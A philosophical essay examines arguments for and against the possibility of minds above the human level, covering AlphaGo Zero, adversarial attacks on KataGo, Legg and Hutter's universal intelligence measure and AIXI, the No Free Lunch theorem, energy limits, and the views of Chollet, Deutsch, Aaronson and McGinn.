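Igor Aleksander objects to the production premise on the grounds that designing a mind better than one's own requires complete self-knowledge. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, claims that information theory makes it impossible for one human mind to fully understand even one other human mind. Szabo was arguing against the idea of general intelligence, but together the two claims would make the production premise hopeless, because designers would need an understanding of minds that they could not have.

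AlphaGo Zero is a good test of the assumption that makers have to understand the ability they are creating. Silver and colleagues report that the only knowledge of Go they gave the program was the rules, a scoring method, the size of the board (19 × 19), and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They gave it no advice about good moves, and they could not have supplied the best advice because nobody knew it. One of the researchers, Fan Hui, was the European champion and had already lost to the first version of AlphaGo.

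Szabo may be right that minds can't fully understand each other, but makers don't always need full understanding. They can write a short procedure that finds the ability they want. Chalmers answers Aleksander in much the same way, arguing that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a quite different route from human intelligence, and that people could closely copy a brain before they have a theory of how it works.

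The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord makes a more formal version of the objection. Even with unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer can solve only a certain class of problems. Bringsjord argues that a machine with this limit can never create one that goes beyond it, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replies that this limit is a poor measure of intelligence. If human thinking is ordinary computation, then mice, apes and Einstein all share the limit, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the highest intelligence possible within it. AlphaGo Zero illustrates this reply. With random settings it plays Go very badly, and after 40 days of training it plays far better, though it is still the same kind of program running on the same sort of computer.

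Aleksander could answer that being good at Go is not the same as being intelligent. People have built machines stronger than themselves for centuries, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. This is a fair point, and AlphaGo Zero can't design another Go program, let alone a better one. But if people can build machines that beat them at arithmetic, chess and Go, then no general law prevents a machine from surpassing its makers, and Aleksander needs to explain why the remaining abilities are different.

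Programs can outplay their makers perhaps because the makers don't need to know how to do a task well themselves, only how to tell when a machine has done it well. The rules of Go make this automatic by determining who wins. Nobody has a comparable rule for general intelligence, and people might struggle to judge work far beyond their own.

### Evolution as a maker

Evolution is an older counterexample to Aleksander, since it has no self-knowledge or knowledge of anything else. In steps, the evolutionary argument that Chalmers gives for AI is:

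1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

A critic could answer that evolution had supernatural or non-mechanical help, or was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers therefore suggests adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claims about evolution. Anyone who believes in such help or luck then has to deny step 1, and step 2 becomes easier to accept.

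Arkady Plotnitsky, another of Chalmers's commentators, objects that evolution may have depended on a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. Chalmers replies that a process similar in the relevant ways could reach intelligence by another route, without reproducing the whole history, though he admits he can't prove this.

Luck is a bigger problem for step 2 because of an observer-selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a billion, everyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where it evolved. If evolving intelligence took a billion planets' worth of attempts, people might lack the resources to repeat it by any process.

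Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies, which Chalmers finds fairly convincing. One is the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that gives a hypothesis more weight if it implies that more observers exist. In the example, the easy hypothesis implies a million times as many planets with intelligent life as the hard one. If each such planet has about the same number of observers, the rule multiplies the odds in favour of the easy hypothesis by a million, which exactly cancels the selection effect. The rule is controversial because it favours any theory that fills the universe with observers, even before anyone has looked for them.

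The other reply depends less on philosophy. Our existence guaranteed that we would find that intelligence had evolved in our own ancestors, but not that we would find it anywhere else. Octopuses are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence is evidence that this much intelligence is not a fluke. But octopuses only show that evolution can repeat the steps up to a clever animal. As far as anyone knows, the step from a clever animal to a human happened once, and the selection problem still applies to it.

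The problem is a much weaker defense of Aleksander's position. However lucky evolution was, it produced human minds without understanding them, so understanding can't be a requirement. Luck affects whether people could do the same in a reasonable time.

### Closed rules and a perfect simulator

Unlike evolution, Go programs provide examples above the human level, but under unusually helpful conditions. Both players can see the whole board, the rules determine which moves are legal, and in AlphaGo Zero's version every game ends within 722 moves with a clear winner. A computer can also simulate Go perfectly, so a practice game is a real game. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played more than eight of these games every second for 40 days.

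Szabo's objection about simulation is better than his remark about understanding. He points out that methods of this kind can learn about the world only as far as their simulation of it is accurate. Artificial evolution has designed useful electronic circuits because engineers can simulate circuits well. Most of the world is much harder to simulate. A program that learned medicine by trial and error would need either a very good model of the human body or a great many patients, and each trial might take years.

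AlphaGo Zero is limited evidence for the production premise. It shows that a program trained without human examples can surpass the best human players when practice is easy to generate and success is easy to score. Training on more open-ended problems requires some substitute for both conditions.

### Odd strategies that beat strong programs

Superhuman Go programs still have strange weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and their best attacker won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version. The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. Its "cyclic" strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is until it is too late, and the attacker captures it. One of the researchers learned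 the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

A novice can easily learn the defence. To see whether Go programs could also be protected, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

- **Practice on the problem.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The program learned to beat the original attacker. But a new one, which used a larger ring, won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker didn't depend on a ring at all. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched less deeply, though still at a superhuman level.
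- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final attacker still won 42 per cent of games against deep search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent against shallow search but only 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as much.
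- **A different kind of network.** Some people suspected that the network's design was to blame, because it builds up its view of the board from small local patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new cyclic attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games.

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which people found subtly different and no harder to defend against. The programs had apparently learned to defend against particular rings but not against rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never face a strategy it wouldn't think of using.

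The contest is not quite fair to KataGo. Its settings stay fixed while the attacker practises against it for as long as necessary, and nobody has tested a human champion this way, without letting them learn between games. People might have weaknesses of their own. Shin also had months to study KataGo, and he won the deciding game by playing for territory, not by setting a trap. But a person who falls for the ring once can understand what went wrong and avoid the next version, and KataGo couldn't do this even after many thousands of practice games. If being above someone means being at least as good at everything and better at some things, the best Go programs are not above an amateur even at Go, because the amateur judges one kind of position better.

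## A theoretical maximum of intelligence

Perfect play is an upper limit in chess and Go, though nobody knows what it looks like. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence in general has a similar limit. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, people would already be at the limit. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but no real computer could carry it out. Players in a chess world could keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

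If the real world is like either of these, the possibility premise depends on how far people are below the limit. To work that out, we need a definition of intelligence that covers more than games.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition that they distilled from those of many experts: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, a dog or a program. It takes turns with its environment, which sends it an observation and a reward, and it responds with an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The formal measure is

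Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

- **π** is the agent, described as a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- ***E*** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
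- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
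- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

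A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons, and the agent gets two presses. A correct press pays ½. In the first environment the left button always pays, and in the second the right button always pays. Suppose also that the shortest program for the first is 2 bits long and the shortest for the second is 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.)

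Two agents take the test. Both stay with a button that pays and switch if it doesn't, but one begins with the left button and the other with the right. The left-first agent collects 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second, and the right-first agent does the reverse:

Υ(left-first) = 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × ½ ≈ 0.266

Υ(right-first) = 1/4 × ½ + 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.156

The left-first agent is the more intelligent, because it begins with the simpler guess and still learns from a mistake. It also has the highest score any agent could get here. Full marks in both environments would add up to 0.281, but the first press is always a guess, so no agent can be sure of getting it right in both.

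Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks very low because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations ranks above it. An agent that also remembers the previous step ranks higher still, since it can learn patterns such as "alternate between up and down".

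### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before the measure. (According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ.) Before each action, it does the following:

1. It considers every computable environment it might be in, and starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)) for each.
2. It adjusts those weights according to how well each environment fits what has happened so far, and drops any that don't fit at all.
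3. It works out every possible future for every course of action, with the probabilities that the remaining environments imply.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

In the toy case, the left-first agent is AIXI. It gives more weight to the environment in which pressing left brings a reward, so it tries left first. If pressing left brings no reward, it rules out that environment and switches.

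No computer can run the full version of AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run for ever. Alan Turing proved that there is no general method for identifying which ones. Even without this problem, working out every possible future would take far too long. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", which means roughly that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when it had. He regards AIXI more as a definition than as an algorithm.

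In theory, ordinary programs can get close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which rewards count for less the later they arrive. A program could therefore store AIXI's response to everything that might happen in the first *k* steps and do anything afterwards. With a large enough *k*, its score would be as close to the maximum as desired.

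This proves that programs near the maximum exist, but it doesn't help anyone make one. If each step had only four possible observations, a table for 100 steps would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, and nobody knows how to fill them in. Finding such a program is an extreme case of the problem AI Impacts illustrated with the hash function, where an answer exists but no practical search will find it.

AIXI is also not the best agent to have on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about this planet will do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. AIXI begins with no knowledge of roads and would have to learn about crashes.

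### The choice of reference machine

In the toy case, I assumed the first program was shorter. Neither button is inherently simpler than the other, and a different reference machine could swap the two programs' lengths. The right-first agent would then score 0.266 and the left-first agent 0.156, although neither agent had changed.

For some purposes, the choice of reference machine doesn't matter much. Any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing machines alters the complexity of anything by at most the length of that program. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program could generate, and changing machines adds at most a constant to that number.

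Legg and Hutter knew that their ranking of agents could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter later showed that there is no such guarantee. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which works like this:

- Choose any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing".
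- Describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but pays nothing for ever once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
- Choose a reference machine on which that environment has a very short program, so that AIXI gives it a very large weight from the start.

AIXI will now obey the rule unless it expects almost no reward for doing so. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because an agent that obeys has the same experiences whether or not hell exists. In a prediction task where the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI would keep following it and do worse than random guessing.

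AIXI with a bad enough reference machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses a normal machine, and an ordinary AIXI can score close to zero on a measure that uses a bad one. For any computable rule of behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

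Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, so the dogmatic ones can't be ruled out just by requiring a natural one, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. One attempt at a definition looked for the machines that others would most often end up simulating, but it failed because the probabilities never converge. Another idea is to require short translations to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. A dogmatic machine could also pass this test fairly easily. If it has to make AIXI obey the rule only when AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, it can run an ordinary machine's programs with only about ten extra bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the problem without solving it.

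Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. AIXI gets stuck because it starts collecting rewards before learning enough to correct its initial assumptions. A version with extra exploration eventually does well on average, whichever machine is chosen. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, so it hardly counts as ideal intelligence either.

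The simpler test is whether one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at some things. In the same article, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent passes this test against any other if "everything" means every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions diverge, rewards one forever and never rewards the other. A machine could surpass us at physics, law and poetry and still lose to us in an environment that rewards agents for doing exactly what a human would do. So we can rank one mind above another only on tasks that somebody has reason to care about.

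This doesn't seriously weaken the possibility premise, which isn't about absurd environments. But we can't use the measure to find how far people are above mice, because its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice and nobody can calculate the scores. It does show that a maximum is a coherent idea, once somebody has decided how much each kind of problem matters.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics go further and use mathematics to argue that general intelligence is impossible. They rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, whose best-known version David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It applies to methods that search a finite set for a good option. If every way of assigning values to the options is equally likely, then all search methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average.

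An example with three boxes shows why. Each box is either empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens any two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight. No method of choosing the second box based on the first can change this, because the first box's contents carry no information about the other two.

Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence can't exist. The AI researcher François Chollet also used it in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. On this view, a mind that is good at one class of problems must do poorly at another. The human mind is suited to human problems, and no mind is better than another overall.

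A contributor to an online discussion of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, replies that the theorem needs every possible problem to be equally likely, and the world is nothing like that. The contributor adds that nobody expects a superintelligent machine to cope with a universe of pure randomness. Real boxes usually come with clues, such as a smell or a label, and some minds use these better than others. Legg and Hutter similarly answer that their measure gives unequal weights to environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

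I think this reply succeeds, partly because the theorem would otherwise also rule out people being more intelligent than mice. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a mouse, and a mouse does no better than a random number generator. People are still more intelligent than mice, so the theorem can't rule out a machine more intelligent than people.

Legg and Hutter say that a more general theorem of this kind might exist for computable agents, although they don't know of one. If people scored above the limit set by such a theorem, that would prove that human thought involves something no computer can do.

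### Energy and the brain

A different argument for a ceiling comes from physics. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a fundamental physical limit on intelligence among the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh has collected. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably do prevent infinite intelligence, but that today's computers are so far from the limits that enormous change is still possible.

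The best-known limit concerns energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

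Estimates of what the brain actually does are far lower. Hutter cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations a second, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book. The estimates behind it came from counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the cortex that processes sound. At those rates, the energy limit would allow between about 700,000 and 7 million erasures for each operation. One operation can erase many bits, so the real gap is smaller. If each operation took a thousand erasures, the brain would still use 700 to 7,000 times the minimum energy.

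So the brain is probably not close to the energy limit, but this doesn't tell us much about intelligence. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer could in principle do much of its work without erasing anything. A machine also isn't restricted to the brain's 20 watts. More importantly, the comparison counts operations, and a brain that did the same things a thousand times faster would only be a speed superintelligence.

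Physics limits how much computing a mind can do, but what the computing achieves depends on the problem and the method. Even a large increase in computing can achieve little. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need 30 times as much computing for each further move it looked ahead. A million times as much computing would let it see only about four moves further, two for each player. Good programs avoid most of this work by ignoring bad moves, which takes a better method rather than more energy.

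### How near the top people are

Hutter says that, at face value, a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he gives some reasons for caution. One, which Chalmers also noted, is that the size of a gain depends on the scale. If an agent's intelligence is *I* and the maximum is 1, using 1/(1 − *I*) instead turns a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 into a rise from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he adds that a tiny lead might still decide the outcome, as it does in a sprint. Go gives some support to this, since tiny losses on each move can add up to a clear defeat.

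Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on their measure. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain deals with human senses, and some learning programs might do as well or better in environments that look nothing like ours. Hutter writes elsewhere that he doubts people are close to the maximum. He can't rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense for the person's actual goals. Still, he knows of no good argument that the increase in intelligence from worms to dogs to people stops with us.

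Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have reached the upper limit of intelligence just when it produced humans. Evolution was not directed towards the highest possible intelligence, and our ancestors' brains were growing until fairly recently. So it would be a coincidence, as McDermott also thought, if the first species able to start a civilisation were already at that limit.

This argument is good if intelligence, like height, has many equally spaced levels. It is weaker if progress slows near the top, because many quite different minds would then be close together just below the limit, and a species could be among them without coincidence.

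Chollet now defends a similar view. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the new tasks are from those it practised on. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on Chollet's puzzles, uses the same definition. It separates intelligence from skill because developers can increase a system's skill through unlimited practice. A professional who played ten games of Go every day for 30 years would have played about 110,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. On Chollet's definition, the program's greater skill is therefore no evidence of greater intelligence.

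In a more recent post, which the blogger Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio "with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly round. According to Towell, Chollet also claims that humans are already close to the bound. He grants that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

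Chollet is right that efficiency of this kind has a limit. Suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely rules is true, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. No mind can be certain of finding the rule in fewer than ten observations, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Someone who needs eleven observations could therefore improve by at most one.

It is unclear whether people are that close to the limit. Towell's main evidence for Chollet's view is that people score about 85 per cent on the ARC puzzles, which give only a few examples of each rule, while AI systems scored much lower. AI systems have since passed that figure on the original puzzles. But neither score would settle the question, because the puzzles measure how many answers are right, not how few examples a perfect learner would have needed. To calculate that, we would have to specify what the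 learner knows at the start, which raises the problem of the reference machine again. A difference of 100 bits between two machines hardly matters over a million predictions, but it could determine the result in a puzzle with three examples.

Even if Chollet is right about people, a limit on efficiency doesn't limit ability. Of two minds that learn equally well from each observation, the one that has seen a thousand times as much and can keep it all in mind will be able to do more. Hutter similarly says that minds at the maximum could still differ in their speed and in the information available to them. Chollet can reply that this isn't a difference in intelligence, but the possibility premise is about more capable minds, whether or not people call their advantages intelligence.

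Chollet's claim about tools therefore matters more here than his claim about the bound. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to think about them roughly seven at a time and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. He also uses the No Free Lunch theorem more carefully than most critics do. He takes it to show that a mind can be optimal only for a particular mixture of problems, not that all minds are equal. Evolution shaped ours for problems with a few interacting parts, so we might be close to the limit on those and far from it on others.

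Towell's example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how their many components affect one another. Scientists had tried for decades to do this reliably, with the help of supercomputers. He concludes that AlphaFold does something different in kind from human thought. That may be too strong, since people designed the program and it learned from structures that people had measured. With enough paper and an enormous amount of time, a person could do all of AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand, but they probably would not understand the protein any better afterward.

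## The argument that humans can already understand everything

Chollet thinks tools can supply most of what people lack in speed and memory. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that with such tools people could understand anything in nature. Deutsch is best known for the idea of a universal quantum computer. Barnum (2012), in a review of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, considers that idea a major and lasting contribution to science. Deutsch's case against the possibility premise also starts from what computers can do.

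Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, quotes the main passages from the book. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview, got a fuller version from him. Put together, the argument runs:

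1. A brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits on speed and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. People can extend their speed and memory, with pencil and paper, with computers, and perhaps one day with hardware added to the brain. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. Specialised parts make no lasting difference. If another mind had a module for mathematical insight that people lacked, a device that computed the same signals could supply it.
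4. Everything in nature can be explained. Deutsch thinks a realm that only superhumans could explain would be no better than a myth about gods.
5. People are universal explainers, meaning that they can create any explanation there is.
6. So no other mind can understand something that people can't. It can differ from ours only in speed, in memory and in what it has learned so far.
7. Animals don't create explanations at all, so no mind can stand to us as we stand to them.

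Deutsch doesn't deny that people could build a thinking machine. He guesses that every real AI would be a person, and so a universal explainer like us. He finds it conceivable that there are other levels of universality, but he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes there are none.

Some of Deutsch's readers are less cautious than he is. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post, uses his idea to argue that language models will never become minds of this sort, because they remix what people have written and don't invent explanations. This claim is about only one kind of machine, and it could be false even if Deutsch is right that nothing surpasses an explainer.

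### The same computer with a different program

The claim about universal computers rests on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. A single machine, given suitable instructions, can carry out any procedure that any other such machine can. It does this by recording the other machine's state and updating the record one step at a time, which a patient person with enough paper could also do.

But this doesn't separate people from animals. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if somebody could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. The ape has less memory, but people don't use all of theirs at once. On Deutsch's view, then, apes and people differ mostly in their programs, and the ape's nearly adequate hardware doesn't help it understand quantum theory. The first three steps therefore allow for another program as far above the human one as the human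 one is above the ape's, and only the claims about explanation could rule it out.

Chalmers made a similar point when he replied to Selmer Bringsjord that a mouse and Einstein may share all the limits of an ordinary computer. This also counts against Deutsch's first step, because if sharing those limits doesn't make a mouse Einstein's equal, it doesn't make people equal to every other mind that has them.

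Bringsjord also argues that AI will never even reach the human level, because people already exceed the limits of ordinary computers and machines can't. This directly contradicts Deutsch. Elsewhere, Bringsjord has supported the claim about people with Gödelian arguments, which start from the limits of formal proof. Chalmers rejects those arguments and adds that if brains do use some natural process that no computer can imitate, engineers could presumably build the same process into a machine.

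Even an ordinary computer might build a machine that exceeds those limits. The theory of computation limits what a computer can produce from its own resources with digital inputs and outputs. But a computer that controlled physical equipment could assemble something that exploited non-computable processes, if nature contains any. So Bringsjord's arguments don't give a good reason to reject either premise, whether or not people exceed the limits of ordinary computers.

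### Whether explaining comes in degrees

Deutsch told Patel that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. He defends it by arguing that each proposed limit on understanding is a bad explanation, no better than the claim that Patel had turned into a robot a minute earlier and was reciting prepared sentences. He thinks anyone who says something is impossible should explain why.

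Deutsch thinks people could understand a law of nature even if it contained a function whose values nobody could calculate. Physicists would lose some predictions, but they could still name the function, write it into the law and study its properties, as mathematicians have done with propositions that no method can decide.

This is a good answer to someone who says only that there may be things we can't understand. But it doesn't establish that people can explain everything. That claim also needs support, and Deutsch admits that we have little explanation of how people came to have this ability. His comparison with myths is weaker still. Quantum phenomena aren't supernatural even though chimpanzees can't explain them, and a part of nature that only superhumans could explain would also follow natural laws.

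Deutsch's argument requires that a creature either has the ability to explain completely or lacks it. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a small amount of creativity, and if a cat's creativity has a limit, ours might too. Deutsch replied that inherited programs can handle situations that are new in detail, as when a wolf chases a rabbit between trees it has never seen. He said a dog caught in a bush will shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making things briefly worse to get out. He thinks no animal can do what people do when they tell a story.

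Patel also asked about differences between people. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain defects. He said the others lack background knowledge and a strong enough wish to acquire it, like someone who would quite like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work.

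Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured factor, such as how adults treat a child at a particular age, might be responsible. The twins' scores don't settle the question, because an IQ test measures how well someone does in an hour or two, not what they could eventually understand. But Deutsch's answer makes his theory very hard to test, because whenever someone fails to understand something, he can say they didn't know enough or weren't motivated enough.

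### Aaronson's ceiling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Ray Kurzweil's predictions. His conclusion is narrower than Deutsch's. He thinks superintelligent machines are compatible with the known laws of physics and may eventually exist, though he doubts they are near. But he has "real trouble with" the idea that we would understand them no better than dogs understand us.

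Aaronson compares this idea to the mistake of expecting some machines to be as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Computing power has a ceiling, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other one, though some are slower. He allows that a human who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do would be very impressive. The rest of us could still understand what happened, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

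Aaronson offers the ceiling on computation as an analogy, not as a proof about minds, and he doesn't claim that people can explain everything. The analogy is also awkward, because in it a difference in memory produces a difference in kind. A Turing machine can do more than a finite automaton because it can write on an unlimited tape. Suppose both have to check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. An automaton with 100 states could face any number of opening brackets from 0 to 100, which makes 101 cases, so at least two of these must leave it in the same state. From then on it can't tell them apart, so it will give a wrong answer in one of them, however much time it has.

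A contributor to the forum discussion objects to Deutsch that "there is no jump to infinity", because real brains and computers have finite memories. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This seems right about computation, because someone who can always fetch another sheet of paper isn't limited to 100 states. But that person might not understand what is on all the sheets.

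### One operation a second

A large language model may use about 10¹² arithmetical operations to produce one word, roughly two for each of 500 billion numbers stored in its network. Suppose a person does the same arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second, without ever stopping. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one word takes

10¹² / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32,000 years.

That is about 400 lifetimes of 80 years. An answer of 300 words would take nearly ten million years.

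At the end, the person would have the right word and could check every sum that led to it, but would probably have no idea why the model produced that word. One contributor to the forum discussion compares the case to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. He adds that at kindergarten age he could have learned every operation in a calculation about semiconductors, but he wouldn't have known what any of it was for, and he couldn't have worked out a piece again if he had forgotten it.

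Deutsch treats computing and explaining as different abilities, so he doesn't have to say that doing the sums is enough for understanding. The person doing them could study the calculation as a scientist studies the weather, by guessing at patterns and testing the guesses, and might find a short explanation. But there may be no short explanation. If the best one had a million interacting parts, somebody could confirm each part and still never see how they fit together.

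His remedy would be to add hardware to the brain until the explanation fitted. The same contributor accepts that his future self could come to understand anything if engineers extended his brain slowly enough, but he doubts that this future self could explain it all to him as he is now. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the possibility premise compares possible minds with human minds as they are. If people would have to become much more capable to keep up, then more capable minds are possible. Deutsch's second step also gives some support to the production premise, since it assumes that technology could raise people to the level of any other mind.

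It is unclear whether speed and memory alone could make a difference as large as the one between species. Speed probably couldn't, because people can get the same result by taking longer. A long-lasting civilisation could finish even a task that takes 32,000 years. For the same reason, Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project is a doubtful example of a different kind of mind.

Memory is a better candidate because, as Towell points out, a notebook doesn't let anyone think about more things at once. This limit doesn't matter for problems that can be broken into small pieces, such as long multiplication. Nobody has identified an important problem that people could never break into manageable pieces, and people have a long record of finding ways to break problems up. That record is better evidence for Deutsch's view than the theory of computation.

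### Questions closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky take the opposite view, that there are questions humans can never answer. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He compares people with rats, which can learn to run many mazes but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers. Our minds are biological organs, and the same structure that makes us good at some things presumably makes us bad at others.

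McGinn calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that thing. In a 1989 article, he argued that human minds are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, which doesn't show them their brains, and looking at a brain doesn't show them any experiences. Scientists infer things that nobody can see, such as electrons, but McGinn thought that inferences from physical evidence would only lead to more physical concepts. He thought the link between brain and experience was an ordinary part of nature that humans happen to be unable to grasp.

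Unlike Rees's speculation, McGinn's argument offers the explanation of the limit that Deutsch demands, but it is not conclusive. Physicists have formed concepts very unlike anything they perceive, and most of these would have been hard to predict, so it is risky to say which concepts people will never form.

If McGinn and Chomsky are right that there are questions humans can't answer, Deutsch's main argument against the possibility of minds above ours fails, because another kind of mind may be able to answer them. But it doesn't follow that such a mind is possible, since these questions might be beyond every mind. A mind that could answer them might also be unable to understand things that people understand easily, in which case it would be different from ours but not above it.

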